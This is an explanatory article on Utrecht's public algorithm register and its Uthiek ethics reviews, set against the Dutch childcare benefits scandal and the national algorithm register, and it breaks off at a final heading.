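# Utrecht's public algorithm register and ethics reviews of municipal algorithms

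## Why Dutch governments began publishing their algorithms, and how Utrecht started

The Dutch city of Utrecht has a public algorithm register, which describes the algorithms that the city judges to have an impact on residents. It presented the register in October 2020. The city also uses a digital ethics method called Uthiek (short for *Utrechtse ethiek*, "Utrecht ethics"), in which a small team, also called Uthiek, discusses digital projects with their owners and considers them in light of eight values. In December 2022 the Dutch government launched a National Algorithm Register, a website where all kinds of public bodies can describe their algorithms. Utrecht now publishes there as well.

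### What a city does with algorithms, and who answers for them

An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows to calculate, decide or predict. The term covers both simple decision trees and machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. According to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Onderzoeksplan Algoritmes* (2025), a plan for investigating the city's algorithms, many of the algorithms on Utrecht's list belong to the departments for permits, supervision and enforcement; city services; work and income; and safety. They mostly help staff do routine work faster or check whether people follow the rules. A city saves time and money and may make fewer mistakes, but it also risks treating an exceptional case like all the others, and a design choice in the model can have serious unintended effects.

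Residents usually cannot tell whether an algorithm influenced a decision about them, or which data were used. An algorithm register is meant to let them find out. Each entry describes one algorithm, giving details an outsider can check, such as its purpose and the data it uses.

The mayor and aldermen form the college, the city's executive, and the departments work under it. The elected council sets the limits within which the college makes policy, and oversees the result. The Utrecht Court of Audit (in Dutch, Rekenkamer Utrecht) is an independent municipal body that investigates the city's work. It reports to the council after civil servants have had a chance to correct the facts and the college has responded to the conclusions. The Court of Audit has no powers over the partners and contractors that work for the city. In early 2025, council groups asked for attention to the algorithms those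 organisations use, but the council has to rely on the college for this. In their 2022–2026 agreement, the coalition parties promised to raise the subject with partners and when buying services.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Algorithms became a political subject in the Netherlands largely because of what happened at the national tax authority, the Belastingdienst. Since 2005 the state has paid part of parents' childcare costs, with the lowest-income parents generally receiving the most. The tax authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, pays the benefit in advance and settles the amount afterwards. In the early years it sometimes checked applications as late as five years after paying.

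In the spring of 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits, and politicians wanted a harder line on fraud. According to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a 2020 report by a committee of the lower house of parliament, the benefits office Toeslagen then received €25 million for extra supervision, on condition that it recoup the money every year by reducing undue payments. Its managers used that figure to guide their decisions until 2019.

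Parents came under scrutiny in two main ways, and it matters a good deal which of the two one is talking about.

One was a risk-classification model that Toeslagen used from 2013 to pick out applications likely to contain errors. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed in July 2020, gives the fullest account of how it worked. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard with a few dozen indicators, among them the distance between the family's home and the childcare location. Every month the model used the scorecard to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1, and employees checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. Toeslagen described the rule a little differently, saying that in principle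 it selected everything above 0.8, topped up with the highest scores below it. The employees could not see which indicators had produced a score. Selection could delay a parent's payment, and often led to a letter asking for proof.

One of the indicators recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. The investigators could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority said it began in 2013. The director of Toeslagen told them that a foreign nationality did not produce a high score by itself but added to the risk when other indicators were present. Toeslagen removed the indicator in 2018 because it had stopped predicting errors. In July 2017 the tax authority had told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in writing that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director did not concede until April 2019 that the tax authority's answers had been incorrect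 or incomplete.

Parents could also lose their benefits without the model, through group checks. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to pursue people who organised large-scale benefit fraud. When the team suspected a childcare organisation, Toeslagen could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it before investigating any of them. Officials talked of an "80/20" approach, assuming without supporting figures that 80% of such a group was in the wrong. In the CAF 11 case, Toeslagen pursued the parents even though investigators had concluded that the childcare organisation had committed no fraud. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the case in August 2017.

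The tax authority maintained that the model did not choose the CAF cases, although the team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores to add to a tip it had received. Officials also used nationality in these cases. In January 2014 they had a tip about false gift deductions in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, which led to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Toeslagen then searched its files for everyone with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why a tip about so few people had led to such a large search. It also could not confirm the tax authority's statement that it took no further action against the group.

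The way Toeslagen treated mistakes made its checks disastrous for parents. If an official found a missing signature, or a parent had not paid the full required personal contribution, Toeslagen reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. Parents had generally already spent that money on childcare. Those whom Toeslagen suspected of intent or gross negligence were also denied a repayment plan suited to their income. They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and if they failed, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. Between 2012 and 2019, it labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as cases of intent or gross negligence. A later sample suggested that 94% of these labels were unjustified by present standards, because officials had not properly recorded the reason, had not explained it to the parents, or had no clear case of intent or gross negligence.

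Uijlenbroek (2020), who led the tax authority from 2017 to 2020, acknowledged in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that repayments sometimes ran to tens of thousands of euros and had pushed families into poverty. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a second parliamentary inquiry, presented its report in *Speech Michiel van Nispen* and quoted Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who had received a letter demanding €125,000. Other families lost their homes or broke up. The Dutch cabinet fell over the affair in 2021.

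### How much of the harm came from the model

The investigators looked at different parts of the affair, so it is easy to cite one's findings against another's. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined nationality data and found three unlawful practices: keeping the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file, using nationality in the model, and using it to search for organised fraud. It also judged the last two discriminatory. It fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The minister did not contest the facts and accepted that the model should never have used nationality.

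Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) went further and called the use of the model racial profiling. It also objected to the use of a self-learning system whose workings neither parents nor officials could see. However, it described the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

The parliamentary committee of 2020 blamed people and institutions. Parliament had passed the benefits law without a hardship clause, against the advice of the Council of State, because the cabinet at the time wanted an operation that ran like a machine. The law did not clearly require the all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the state's own lawyer had advised Toeslagen that it could set a lower benefit and should assess each case individually, and had called the all-or-nothing approach merely arguable. Toeslagen chose that approach anyway, and the Council of State, which is also the highest administrative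 court, upheld it until October 2019. The report is weak evidence that the model was not at fault, however, because the committee's assignment left out blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Tweede Kamer's report on the second inquiry, also began its conclusions with wrong choices in designing and applying the law.

These findings fairly clearly separate the model's effects from those of the law and its enforcement. The model helped decide whose application an official would examine, and it exposed people without Dutch nationality to this scrutiny more than others. That is wrong even where the check ended well. The size of the debts and the refusal of payment plans came from the law, officials' reading of it and the courts. Parents in a CAF group could lose everything even if the model had not selected them.

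An accurate register entry for the risk-classification model would have shown that it used nationality, years before the regulator found out, but not that a family could lose a year's benefit over a missing signature. The entry would also have had to come from the same organisation that gave the regulator a wrong answer in 2017.

In January 2021, the cabinet announced a fixed sum in compensation for victims. That October, Amnesty International objected that the scheme ignored individual circumstances and offered no redress for discrimination.

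### Parliament asks for a register

The demand for a national register came out of the debate on the first inquiry. On 19 January 2021 the GroenLinks politician Klaver (2021), in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, argued that deleting nationality from a model does not make it safe, because a place of birth, a postcode or even an IP address can be used to build a similar profile. Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021) therefore asked the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in risk models. They also asked it to set up a register stating which algorithms it uses, for what purpose and on the basis of which datasets, so that everyone could watch for discrimination.

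In a companion motion, Marijnissen, Ploumen and colleagues (2021) called for a plan to remove tainted data and models from the whole government. Toeslagen had by then shut down its risk models, but it had shared their results with other authorities. The cabinet would not commit in advance to abolishing risk models, but it agreed that officials had to check whether their use of data about people's origins was lawful.

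Discrimination was the main argument for a register, but there was also an administrative one. A week after the motion, the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national court of audit, presented *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (2021), for which it had asked the ministries what predictive and prescriptive algorithms they used. Almost no ministry had a good central overview of its algorithms. The auditors also found that most of the algorithms in use were fairly simple, and that as outsiders they could inspect and assess the ones reported to them. That weakens the excuse that such systems are too complicated to explain. The court recommended that the government give citizens insight into algorithms and a place to go with questions.

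The other cause usually mentioned is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system that public bodies, including the tax authority, used to detect fraud. On 5 February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind it intruded too far on citizens' privacy. The ruling mattered partly because it had no direct connection with childcare benefits, which showed that the problem extended beyond one department. In April 2021 two members of parliament, Bouchallikh and Bromet, questioned ministers about an algorithm that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for checks (*Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet*, 2021). They asked whether low literacy might be serving as a proxy for ethnic background in the model, how the project could be reconciled with the SyRI ruling, and when the government would finally carry out Klaver's motion. According to their questions, Rotterdam had no overview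 of its own algorithms, so a register limited to ministries would have missed much of the problem.

The government opened the first version of the National Algorithm Register in December 2022, almost two years after Klaver's motion.

### Utrecht started earlier

Utrecht presented its register in October 2020, before parliament demanded openness in response to the scandal, so the city was not acting on that demand. The parliamentary committee held its hearings in November and reported on 17 December, and Klaver's motion followed a month later.

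Rekenkamer Utrecht traces the city's work on algorithms to 2018, when the GDPR, the European privacy law, came into force. The city then began working out procedures, principles and responsibilities for using and managing them. The GDPR requires organisations to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, which is hard for a city to do without knowing which of its programs use such data. The register seems to have grown out of that administrative work, though Rekenkamer Utrecht gives only the sequence of events, not the officials' reasons.

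As part of this work, Utrecht joined other governments in a consortium called Grip op Algoritmen ("Grip on Algorithms"). One of its aims was a uniform algorithm register, and parliament also wanted a common format.

A weaker version of the claim, that the scandal and the SyRI ruling made publication more urgent or easier to defend, may well be true. The scandal had been in the news since 2018. The court had ruled on SyRI eight months before Utrecht presented its register, and the data protection authority had published its findings on nationality only three months before. Utrecht's officials and politicians must have known about all this. But the only evidence that it influenced them is the timing, whereas the national register was explicitly requested in a motion.

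Utrecht kept developing its register after 2020 in steps, which the city called a growth path. In June 2023, the council learned by letter that the city was adapting the register to the standards of the national register.

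## How Utrecht reviews an algorithm before using it

Utrecht wants every algorithm to go through an ethics check, called the Uthiek assessment, before a department starts using it (Rekenkamer Utrecht, 2025). The assessment ends with advice to the project's owners. The city told Cities for Digital Rights, an international network, that it wanted "an explainable story" whenever it digitised something. Its coalition agreement for 2018–2022 already mentioned ethics assessments for privacy questions, and in 2020 the office of the chief information officer (CIO) set up the Uthiek team to carry them out.

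The fullest account of how this works in practice is Gemeente Utrecht's *Doelmatigheids- en doeltreffendheidsonderzoek Utrechtse ethiek*, a critical report that the city's internal audit department completed in January 2024. It includes a reply from the managers responsible for Uthiek.

### From first contact to advice

An assessment starts when somebody notices that a project needs one. In its Digital City vision for 2021–2025, the city promised to consider fundamental rights and ethics in all digital projects. However, the Uthiek team's policy document did not specify which new or changed applications required an assessment, or how to sign up for one. Project owners mostly found the team through informal contacts. The managers agreed that this was a weakness. To fix it, they put more effort into formal channels in 2023, but the number of assessments fell. They wrote that they had since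 caught up.

The project owner should then send a description of the case. The team held the meeting even when it had not received one, so some participants came unprepared. The managers said they already used fixed formats for assessments and promised to apply them consistently.

The project owner and colleagues meet with members of the Uthiek team and, if available, one or more of three outside advisers. Nobody told project owners to bring specialists from elsewhere in the city organisation, and several later told the auditors that they would have liked to. The owner explains the application, and the team asks questions and notes what remains unclear. The group then discusses the project using the city's value model, which consists of privacy, autonomy, human dignity, health, justice, safety, control over technology and power relations. The auditors link the model to the Rathenau Instituut,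 a Dutch institute that studies technology and society. Health also fits the motto "healthy urban living for everyone" in Gemeente Utrecht's *Visie Digitale Stad 2021-2025* (2021).

The values are most useful where they conflict. More cameras may make a street safer, for example, but they also record people who have done nothing wrong. Safety and privacy often conflict like this, and either can conflict with autonomy. The group considers whether the gain is worth the loss and how the city would explain its choice to residents. Two groups could reasonably reach different answers about the same camera, so a written record of the reasoning is important.

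Uthiek also covers subjects other than algorithms. The files the auditors consulted include assessments of an algorithm for housing sites, of security monitoring, of targeted job advertisements for the city, and of a campaign to reach people who could use a poverty scheme.

The meeting leads to a written report with advice. The Uthiek team cannot stop a project, and the people directly involved decide what to do next. If a department ignores the advice, the policy document allows the matter to go to the college. The auditors noted that the document left out the city's board of directors as a step in between.

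Follow-up on the advice was the weakest part of the procedure. According to the policy document, the team would regularly check whether departments had followed its advice, and project leaders would report on their progress. The auditors found no evidence of either, and nobody in the departments had the task of putting the advice into practice. The managers replied that they followed up informally, when they ran into project staff at the office or in other meetings. They had not recorded the answers. They promised to make checking and documenting the results a fixed part of the procedure.

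### The rule that a person decides

Uthiek is part of a wider set of rules. The letter the council received in June 2023 also covered the city's internal guidelines, which Rekenkamer Utrecht describes as aimed at conscious and responsible use of algorithms. The city's directors set the policy centrally, and each department has to apply it.

The most important guideline is that a person, not an algorithm, always makes the decision. For instance, software could work out whether a resident qualifies for a parking permit, but an employee would have to grant or refuse it. The Utrecht Court of Audit describes this as the city's preference rather than a ban on automated decisions, and it later found one algorithm that ran without human intervention.

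Even where departments follow it, the rule offers limited protection. Toeslagen's employees also checked applications by hand, but they couldn't see the reasons for the risk scores. An employee who cannot see the reasons for a result, or has no time to question it, will probably confirm it. Compliance checks in Utrecht should therefore examine how often employees depart from an algorithm's result, as well as whether an employee is involved.

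### How Uthiek differs from the DPIA, DEDA and IAMA

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The city uses Uthiek voluntarily to consider whether a project is desirable, which the law may leave open. A sensor that collects no personal data may not need a DPIA but still raise questions about power or control over technology. Utrecht lists the two separately in its register, and the entry for an algorithm that monitors parking pressure names both.

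The Uthiek policy document made the legal framework the starting point for every assessment, presumably because there is little point in discussing whether an unlawful project is desirable. The auditors learned from interviews that staff did not always start there. For some assessments, the DPIA came only afterwards or was never done. The auditors did not say how many.

The managers defended part of this, writing that they no longer started from the law because the core of the conversation was closer to a project's goal and how to reach it. That may well make for a better conversation, but it cannot replace the DPIAs that the law requires, and their reply did not address the missing ones.

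The Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA) is easier to confuse with Uthiek, because both come from Utrecht and deal with values. Utrecht University's Data School developed DEDA in close cooperation with the city's data analysts. It consists of a poster with questions and a handbook that explains them. In the handbook, Data School (2022) describes it as a way to find ethical problems in a data project, become more alert to conflicts between values and document how a decision was made. In the first version, Data School (2022) places its use in grey areas where the law gives no clear rule. Any government body can use DEDA, while Uthiek is tied to Utrecht's own values and is supported by a team. The internal auditors used DEDA as one of the standards for judging Uthiek.

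The other university tool, the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), is a human rights assessment specifically for algorithms. *Algoritmes in actie* (van den Berg and van Berkel, 2025), a booklet for the Data School, illustrates it from the perspective of fundamental rights. Some of these rights, such as privacy, are also on Utrecht's list of values. But a resident can go to court over a fundamental right, which is hardly possible with a value such as "power relations". A city that uses only Uthiek could therefore discuss an algorithm thoughtfully and still miss a violation of rights, particularly if no lawyer takes part.

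### What the internal auditors found

Dutch municipal law requires the college to examine periodically whether its policies are efficient and effective. Utrecht's college leaves this to the internal audit department, which carries out two studies a year and chose Uthiek as the subject of one. The auditors read documents, analysed data, interviewed people inside and outside the organisation, and looked closely at four assessments from 2022.

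The auditors sampled only four assessments, about a sixth of those they could trace for that year. That is enough to show that a step in the procedure was missing, but not how often things went wrong. Participants also told the auditors that the assessments had made project owners more aware of ethical questions, which is encouraging but self-reported. Nobody recorded what happened to the advice, so the auditors could not establish how often it changed a project.

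The numbers were the most embarrassing finding. The city had set a target of at least 50 assessments a year.

| Year | Assessments the auditors could trace | What the city had reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | No separate figure |
| 2021 | 24 | 50 |
| 2022 | 23 | 50 in one document, 105 in another |
| 2023, to August | 15 | Not yet reported |

The figure of 105 comes from the 2022 annual accounts. Another city document gave 100 as the total since Uthiek began, so somebody may have entered a running total as a single year's result. Even as a running total, 105 would have been almost twice the 54 assessments the auditors could trace up to the end of 2022. They called this "overselling" and warned that it could lead managers to make wrong decisions. They suspected the errors arose because the CIO office's management team did not regularly discuss Uthiek's progress.

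The managers attributed the difference to poor filing. They had prioritized doing assessments over storing the reports. After they began tidying the files in September 2023, they found more assessments than the audit had been able to count, but they did not give a new total. They said that a report was missing altogether in only a small number of cases, and that in others they lacked only the latest version. That seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 50.

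The team was in any case too small to meet the target of 50 assessments. At the time of the audit, seven people shared about 2.3 full-time posts on Uthiek. If a full-time employee works 44 weeks a year, the team had about 100 working weeks, or two per assessment. That might have been just enough to prepare, hold, write up and follow up each one, but the team also ran awareness campaigns and answered questions from the council. By 1 November 2023 the trainees had left, and five people with about 1.6 posts remained. They would have had seven working days per assessment if they did nothing else.

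The team's actual pace also indicates that it had too few staff to do 50 assessments a year. Fifteen assessments by August 2023 is equivalent to 22 to 26 a year, or roughly ten for each full-time post. At that pace, the city would have needed about five posts to reach 50 a year, and the remaining 1.6 posts would produce about 16. If the team had done twice as many assessments as the auditors could trace, 2.3 posts would almost have been enough, but 1.6 would still have fallen well short.

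It is also unclear whether 50 was the right number. The auditors found no evidence that the team knew of all the city's digital projects, and the managers admitted that some began without ethical advice. Without a list of projects, nobody can tell what share of them 50 assessments would cover. Anyone setting up a similar system would do better to list the projects and decide which ones must have an assessment before setting a target.

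The managers accepted that part-time roles were not ideal but said they had been the most feasible arrangement so far. They promised to reconsider whether such roles suited the city's ambitions and to check future commitments against the staff available. Because of budget cuts, the city had put on hold its plans to set up a residents' panel on digital ethics and to make the Uthiek method a regular part of the departments' work.

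The Uthiek team also had no official mandate, because neither the board of directors nor the college had formally adopted its policy document. The document was still at version 0.5, and poor record-keeping made it unclear whether it dated from 2021 or 2022. All the team's members had equal rank, and the senior manager with final responsibility had too many other duties to supervise it properly. By contrast, Gemeente Utrecht's *Gegevensbescherming in Utrecht* explains that the law requires the city to have a data protection policy, which the city revises every three years.

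The managers replied that the CIO and the director of operations at the time had not thought formal adoption necessary. They put many of the shortcomings down to pioneering work in a field with no established practice to copy. This explanation has some merit, since Rotterdam, another early adopter, was in a similar position. Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues (2023) judged in *Evaluatie algoritme-governance 2023* that Rotterdam had laid the foundations for governing its algorithms but that the system still had to mature. Utrecht's managers promised to update the policy and have it formally adopted in the second quarter of 2024, and to complete all their improvements by the end of that year.

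### Should Utrecht have an ethics committee?

The managers accepted most of the auditors' criticism, but not this part of it. In their agreement for 2022–2026, the coalition parties promised to set up a committee to advise on ethical questions about new technology. Sixteen months after the agreement was published, the auditors found no plan for setting up the committee. They regarded the existing team and its outside advisers as a first step and presented their recommendations as the way to a proper committee.

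The three unpaid advisers are Utrecht residents whose professional or academic work involves digital ethics. They came from the CIO office's own network, and the city had no documented criteria for seniority, expertise or diversity. They had signed a confidentiality agreement, but no contract set out their role or how much time they would give, and the city had not asked them for the certificate of good conduct it requires from its staff. The team tended to involve whoever was available instead of whoever knew most about the subject. The managers acknowledged that urgent assessments sometimes left the advisers too little time to respond, but said they always involved them properly and on time in high-impact cases, as they had promised the council. In October 2023 the team and the advisers met and agreed on what they expected of each other.

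The managers said they had deliberately chosen not to have a committee. In their view, a committee makes the final decision, while advisers observe and advise. They wanted the people who run a project to remain responsible for explaining and justifying it, and feared that committee members would know too little about a case to decide it well. They wrote that this was happening in some other municipalities, which they did not name. The former CIO, director of operations and alderman for digitalisation had all approved the choice.

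This is a reasonable argument against a veto, because project staff who know that a committee will decide may stop thinking about ethics themselves and concentrate on getting its approval. It is a weaker argument against the committee that the coalition parties promised, whose task was to advise. The auditors, following guidance from the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG), did not require a veto either. They said a committee needs at least a purpose, structured working methods, clear lines of accountability and formal agreements with its members. Utrecht could meet all four conditions and still leave every decision to the project owners.

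The main arguments for a committee are independence and visibility. Members whom the city appoints openly for their expertise are better placed to give unwelcome advice than volunteers from the CIO office's network. A committee can also make it easier for the council to see whether the city takes its advice seriously. In June 2024, Groningen's council received Gemeente Groningen's *Reactie op overwegingen Ethische Commissie generatieve AI* (2024), a letter with action points in response to the city's ethics committee's advice on generative AI. Council members can hold the city to those action points, though one letter does not prove that the committee improves decisions.

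Leaving the decision with project owners can also work, as long as someone records what they did with the advice and why. Nobody in Utrecht kept such records, so the managers had little evidence for saying that the approach was working.

They intended to write the choice for advisers into the new policy. It is unclear whether the city adopted that policy in 2024 as promised, or how many assessments the team has carried out since August 2023. Follow-up was evidently still a problem at the end of 2025, when Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) recommended making Uthiek assessments less non-committal.

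## How an algorithm is entered in the public register

In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the interior ministry said public bodies should first inventory all their algorithms, then decide which belong in the National Algorithm Register, beginning with those that have the most impact. If a department overlooks an algorithm, perhaps because it came inside a supplier's software, nobody will consider it for publication. Utrecht runs this risk too, because its employees do not always follow the city's rules for algorithms, according to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025).

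### Which algorithms count as impactful

National guidance from November 2023 divides algorithms into three categories. Category A is for AI systems that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk, category B for impactful algorithms and category C for all others. An algorithm is impactful if it has direct legal consequences for people, or if it helps determine how the government classifies or approaches a person or group. A program that calculates a welfare benefit meets the first test. One that picks which cafés an inspector visits meets the second, even though it makes no decision about the owner.

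Public bodies had to start without this definition. On 14 November 2022, a few weeks before the national register opened, 22 members of its working group were still exchanging examples of algorithms "with impact", according to notes released by Provincie Zuid-Holland. The software supplier Centric also found no general definition when it compiled *Inventarisatie algoritmes 2023* (2023), a guide to help its municipal customers fill in the register, so it wrote its own, which included software that only advises an official.

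The categories still leave room for judgement. Utrecht and Noordwijk both class the program that selects eligible voters as impactful, while another public body classes a similar one, still in development, as high-risk AI. Utrecht labels everything it publishes impactful, including programs that track birds and predict when lamp posts need replacing. This errs on the side of openness, but residents cannot use the label to find the algorithms that matter most.

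### Filling in the form

An editor at the city then completes a web form. Its fields come from a national publication standard, which the interior ministry explains in its *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2024). The form starts with general information, such as the algorithm's name and status, followed by a part on responsible use. Here the organisation explains what it wants to achieve, how people come into contact with the algorithm and what employees do with the results. It also describes how it manages risks, which law it is carrying out and which impact assessments it has done.

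The "considerations" field is the hardest to fill in well. The organisation should weigh the advantages against the disadvantages, mention the alternatives it considered and explain why using the algorithm is reasonable. The ministry gives the example of a car that scans parked vehicles. The scan car checks more vehicles in the same time and frees staff for other work. In the ministry's view, these benefits justify a higher chance of a wrong fine, especially since drivers can object.

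The last part covers the data, the supplier and the technical design. The organisation should specify the types of personal data and describe the input and output. It should at least mention whether the algorithm is self-learning, which used to be a separate field. Most of the text should be simple enough for the general public, though the technical field may be harder to understand.

The ministry encourages organisations to complete every field but notes that none is compulsory, because no law requires publication. The website handles empty fields in three ways.

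| If the organisation leaves it empty | Fields |
|---|---|
| The site does not publish the entry | Name, short description, organisation, status, contact details, publication category |
| The site displays "Field not filled in" | Theme, start and end dates, goal and impact, considerations, human intervention, risk management, link to the law, impact assessments, data, technical design, supplier |
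| The site displays nothing | Results of impact assessments, reasons for not doing one, source code, description of the legal basis, links to data sources and to the organisation's own pages |

An organisation can therefore withhold its assessment results and source code, which an outsider would need to test its claims, without leaving a visible gap. Open State Foundation, a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, complained in its *Whitepaper 5 sterren model* (2024) that assessment results were rarely available and that entries hardly ever linked to source code. Designers of similar registers could easily improve on the Dutch one by displaying those fields even when they are empty.

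### Publishing, updating and retiring an entry

The text goes online as soon as the organisation's editor releases it, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). The form saves drafts, so an editor can return to an earlier version. A web archive keeps daily copies of the public site. Since February 2024, new entries have had to follow version 1.0 of the standard, and editors have been able to start from templates written by suppliers. A supplier can only describe its product, so the city still has to add which options it switched on.

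When a city stops using an algorithm, the editor changes the status to "out of use" and enters an end date. The standard does not require organisations to list algorithms they no longer use, but Utrecht has kept seven in the register so residents can still look up an algorithm that may have affected them.

Each entry in the Algorithm Register also shows the date of its last change, which is easy to mistake for the date of a review. In January 2026, 43 of the Municipality of Utrecht's entries had last changed on one of two days. An editor saved 28 of them within 17 minutes on 5 September 2025 and the other 15 within 13 minutes on 31 October. Seventeen minutes is too short to reassess 28 algorithms, although staff may have prepared the changes beforehand. An update can also be minor. Between the versions of 1 August and 31 October 2025, the English text of the entry on changes of address changed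 by only a few words, none of which affected the meaning.

### An example: reporting a change of address

The Algorithm Register's entry *Removal declarations* describes software that Utrecht has used since February 2024 to process the new addresses residents must report when they move. The title is odd because the website translates entries into English automatically.

The software checks every report against the city's personal records. It uses the resident's name, current address and future address, and the family relationships of anyone moving along. The city's examples of checks are whether the person is already registered at the new address and whether an investigation into an address is under way. If a report passes all the checks, the software processes it without an official looking at it. If it fails one, it goes to a digital "waiting room", where a Civil Affairs employee assesses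 it.

Centric, which supplies the software, says the software can only approve a report. Only an official can reject one, and the resident can then object and show proof such as a purchase contract. Across Centric's customers, the software handles an average of 80% of address changes automatically. Each municipality decides which checks to use. It can also, for example, approve moves within the city automatically but have an official check those of people returning to the city.

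This division of labour is sensible, since a machine never refuses anyone, but it departs from the city's guideline that a person always makes the decision. Basic parking permits are another exception because Utrecht grants them through a decision tree and leaves appeals to employees. By contrast, *Electors*, the Algorithm Register's entry on selecting voters, says that the algorithm only informs an employee. It also better explains why the city needs an algorithm. The law allows one day to select about 75% of all residents, which nobody could do by hand.

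A resident whose report ends up in the waiting room can learn from the entry that a check failed, but not which one. The city does not publish the full list of checks, the share of reports that officials assess or how long people wait. It could easily publish that share, because the software can output the number of automatic approvals.

Centric also offers a module that checks for people who move often, crowded addresses and addresses with many recent moves. A municipality using it sets a score for each check and a threshold, which together determine how quickly a report goes to an official. A student or seasonal worker in a shared house would presumably fail these checks more often than a family buying a home. Utrecht names Centric as its supplier but does not say whether it uses this module.

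According to the English text, "the Utrecht ethics committee" made sure that the checks did not favour or disadvantage particular groups. A month before the software went into use, Gemeente Utrecht's internal auditors had noted that the city had no such committee. The Uthiek team probably did the check, and the wrong name may come from the automatic translation. More seriously, the city does not explain which groups the reviewers compared, or how. It also writes that monitoring has revealed no unwanted effects, but does not describe what it measured. Residents can ask for the ethics assessment, but the city could have linked to it.

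The entry lists an Uthiek assessment but no DPIA, even though the software uses names, addresses and family relationships. Centric reported in 2023 that a DPIA existed for its product. Utrecht may have done its own and forgotten to list it, or may have judged that the law did not require one. The entry doesn't explain this, although there is a field for doing so.

### What Utrecht has published since 2020

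In January 2026 the register held 45 entries from the Municipality of Utrecht, 38 of them for algorithms in use. Forty entries listed both an Uthiek assessment and a DPIA, and four listed only an Uthiek assessment. One of those four algorithms processes the income of people on supplementary welfare, so the missing DPIA is at least as surprising as in the case of address changes. The remaining entry, for the chatbot Gem, listed a DPIA but no Uthiek assessment, although Utrecht wants every algorithm to have one.

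Many of the programs help run the city. They plan street sweeping and waste collection, estimate noise and air quality, and predict parking revenue. Others deal directly with people. They calculate welfare benefits, match unemployed residents with vacancies, monitor the development of young children and help allocate places at primary schools. The most sensitive programs are for enforcement. They include risk indicators for premises that criminals might use for drugs, for property they might use to launder money, and for young people who might become involved in drug crime. The short description of the youth indicator is a single sentence about its goal, so readers cannot tell from it whether the city assesses individuals or neighbourhoods.

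The seven algorithms out of use include a burglary predictor, a program for petty-crime hotspots, two algorithms from the coronavirus period and an anti-fraud tool from a project in the Overvecht neighbourhood.

The entry for an algorithm that looks for housing sites used to state that no ethics assessment had taken place, although there had been one in June 2022. The city has since corrected it. The mistake made Utrecht look worse than it was, so poor record-keeping is a more likely explanation than concealment. If an entry listed an assessment that never took place, the error would be harder to discover, because a reader who sees "Uthiek" in the list usually cannot open the assessment to check that it exists.

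Utrecht originally published its register on its own data portal. The national standard allows a city to keep a separate register with extra fields and link to it from the national one, but Utrecht adapted its descriptions to the national format and now maintains them on the national site. Out-of-date copies remained on the portal, and someone who finds one through a search engine may take it for the current version. A city that moves its register should remove the old copies or clearly mark them as archived.

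Utrecht was among the first to enter algorithms in the national register but has added few since. The February 2024 figures come from *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024), an article on the local-government news site Gemeente.nu, and the June 2026 figures come from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

| City | Entries in February 2024 | Entries in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
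| Amsterdam | 40 | 69 |
| Utrecht | 38 | 45 |
| The Hague | 29 | 43 |
| Rotterdam | 11 | 28 |

Slow growth may simply mean that Utrecht had already published most of what it uses. It would take a complete inventory to know.

### How complete is the national register?

The national register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms and had 291 by mid-February 2024. It reached 1,424 in May 2026, according to the Algorithm Register, and 1,450 on 5 June. Over the previous eleven months, it grew by about 38 entries a month.

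The total overstates progress. In June 2026 the Algorithm Register classed 41 entries as high-risk AI, 653 as impactful and 757, more than half, as other algorithms, the category with the least effect on people. About 140 of the 342 municipalities had published nothing, among them Zwolle, Dordrecht and Maastricht. Some of Utrecht's neighbours, such as Nieuwegein and Woerden, had not even joined the register.

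Nobody knows exactly how many algorithms are missing from the register. Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) found that only 2% of the government's impactful algorithms had been published after two years. That percentage depends on an estimate of the total, and the register has grown considerably since. Still, the estimate would have to be far too high for the register to have been nearly complete.

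Published entries can also be incomplete. In 2023 the government told the Tweede Kamer that the register held 123 algorithms and that organisations had filled in every field for only some of them. When the Algoritmeregister team asked users that year what they wanted, the main request was for fewer empty or badly completed fields.

### Why publication is still voluntary

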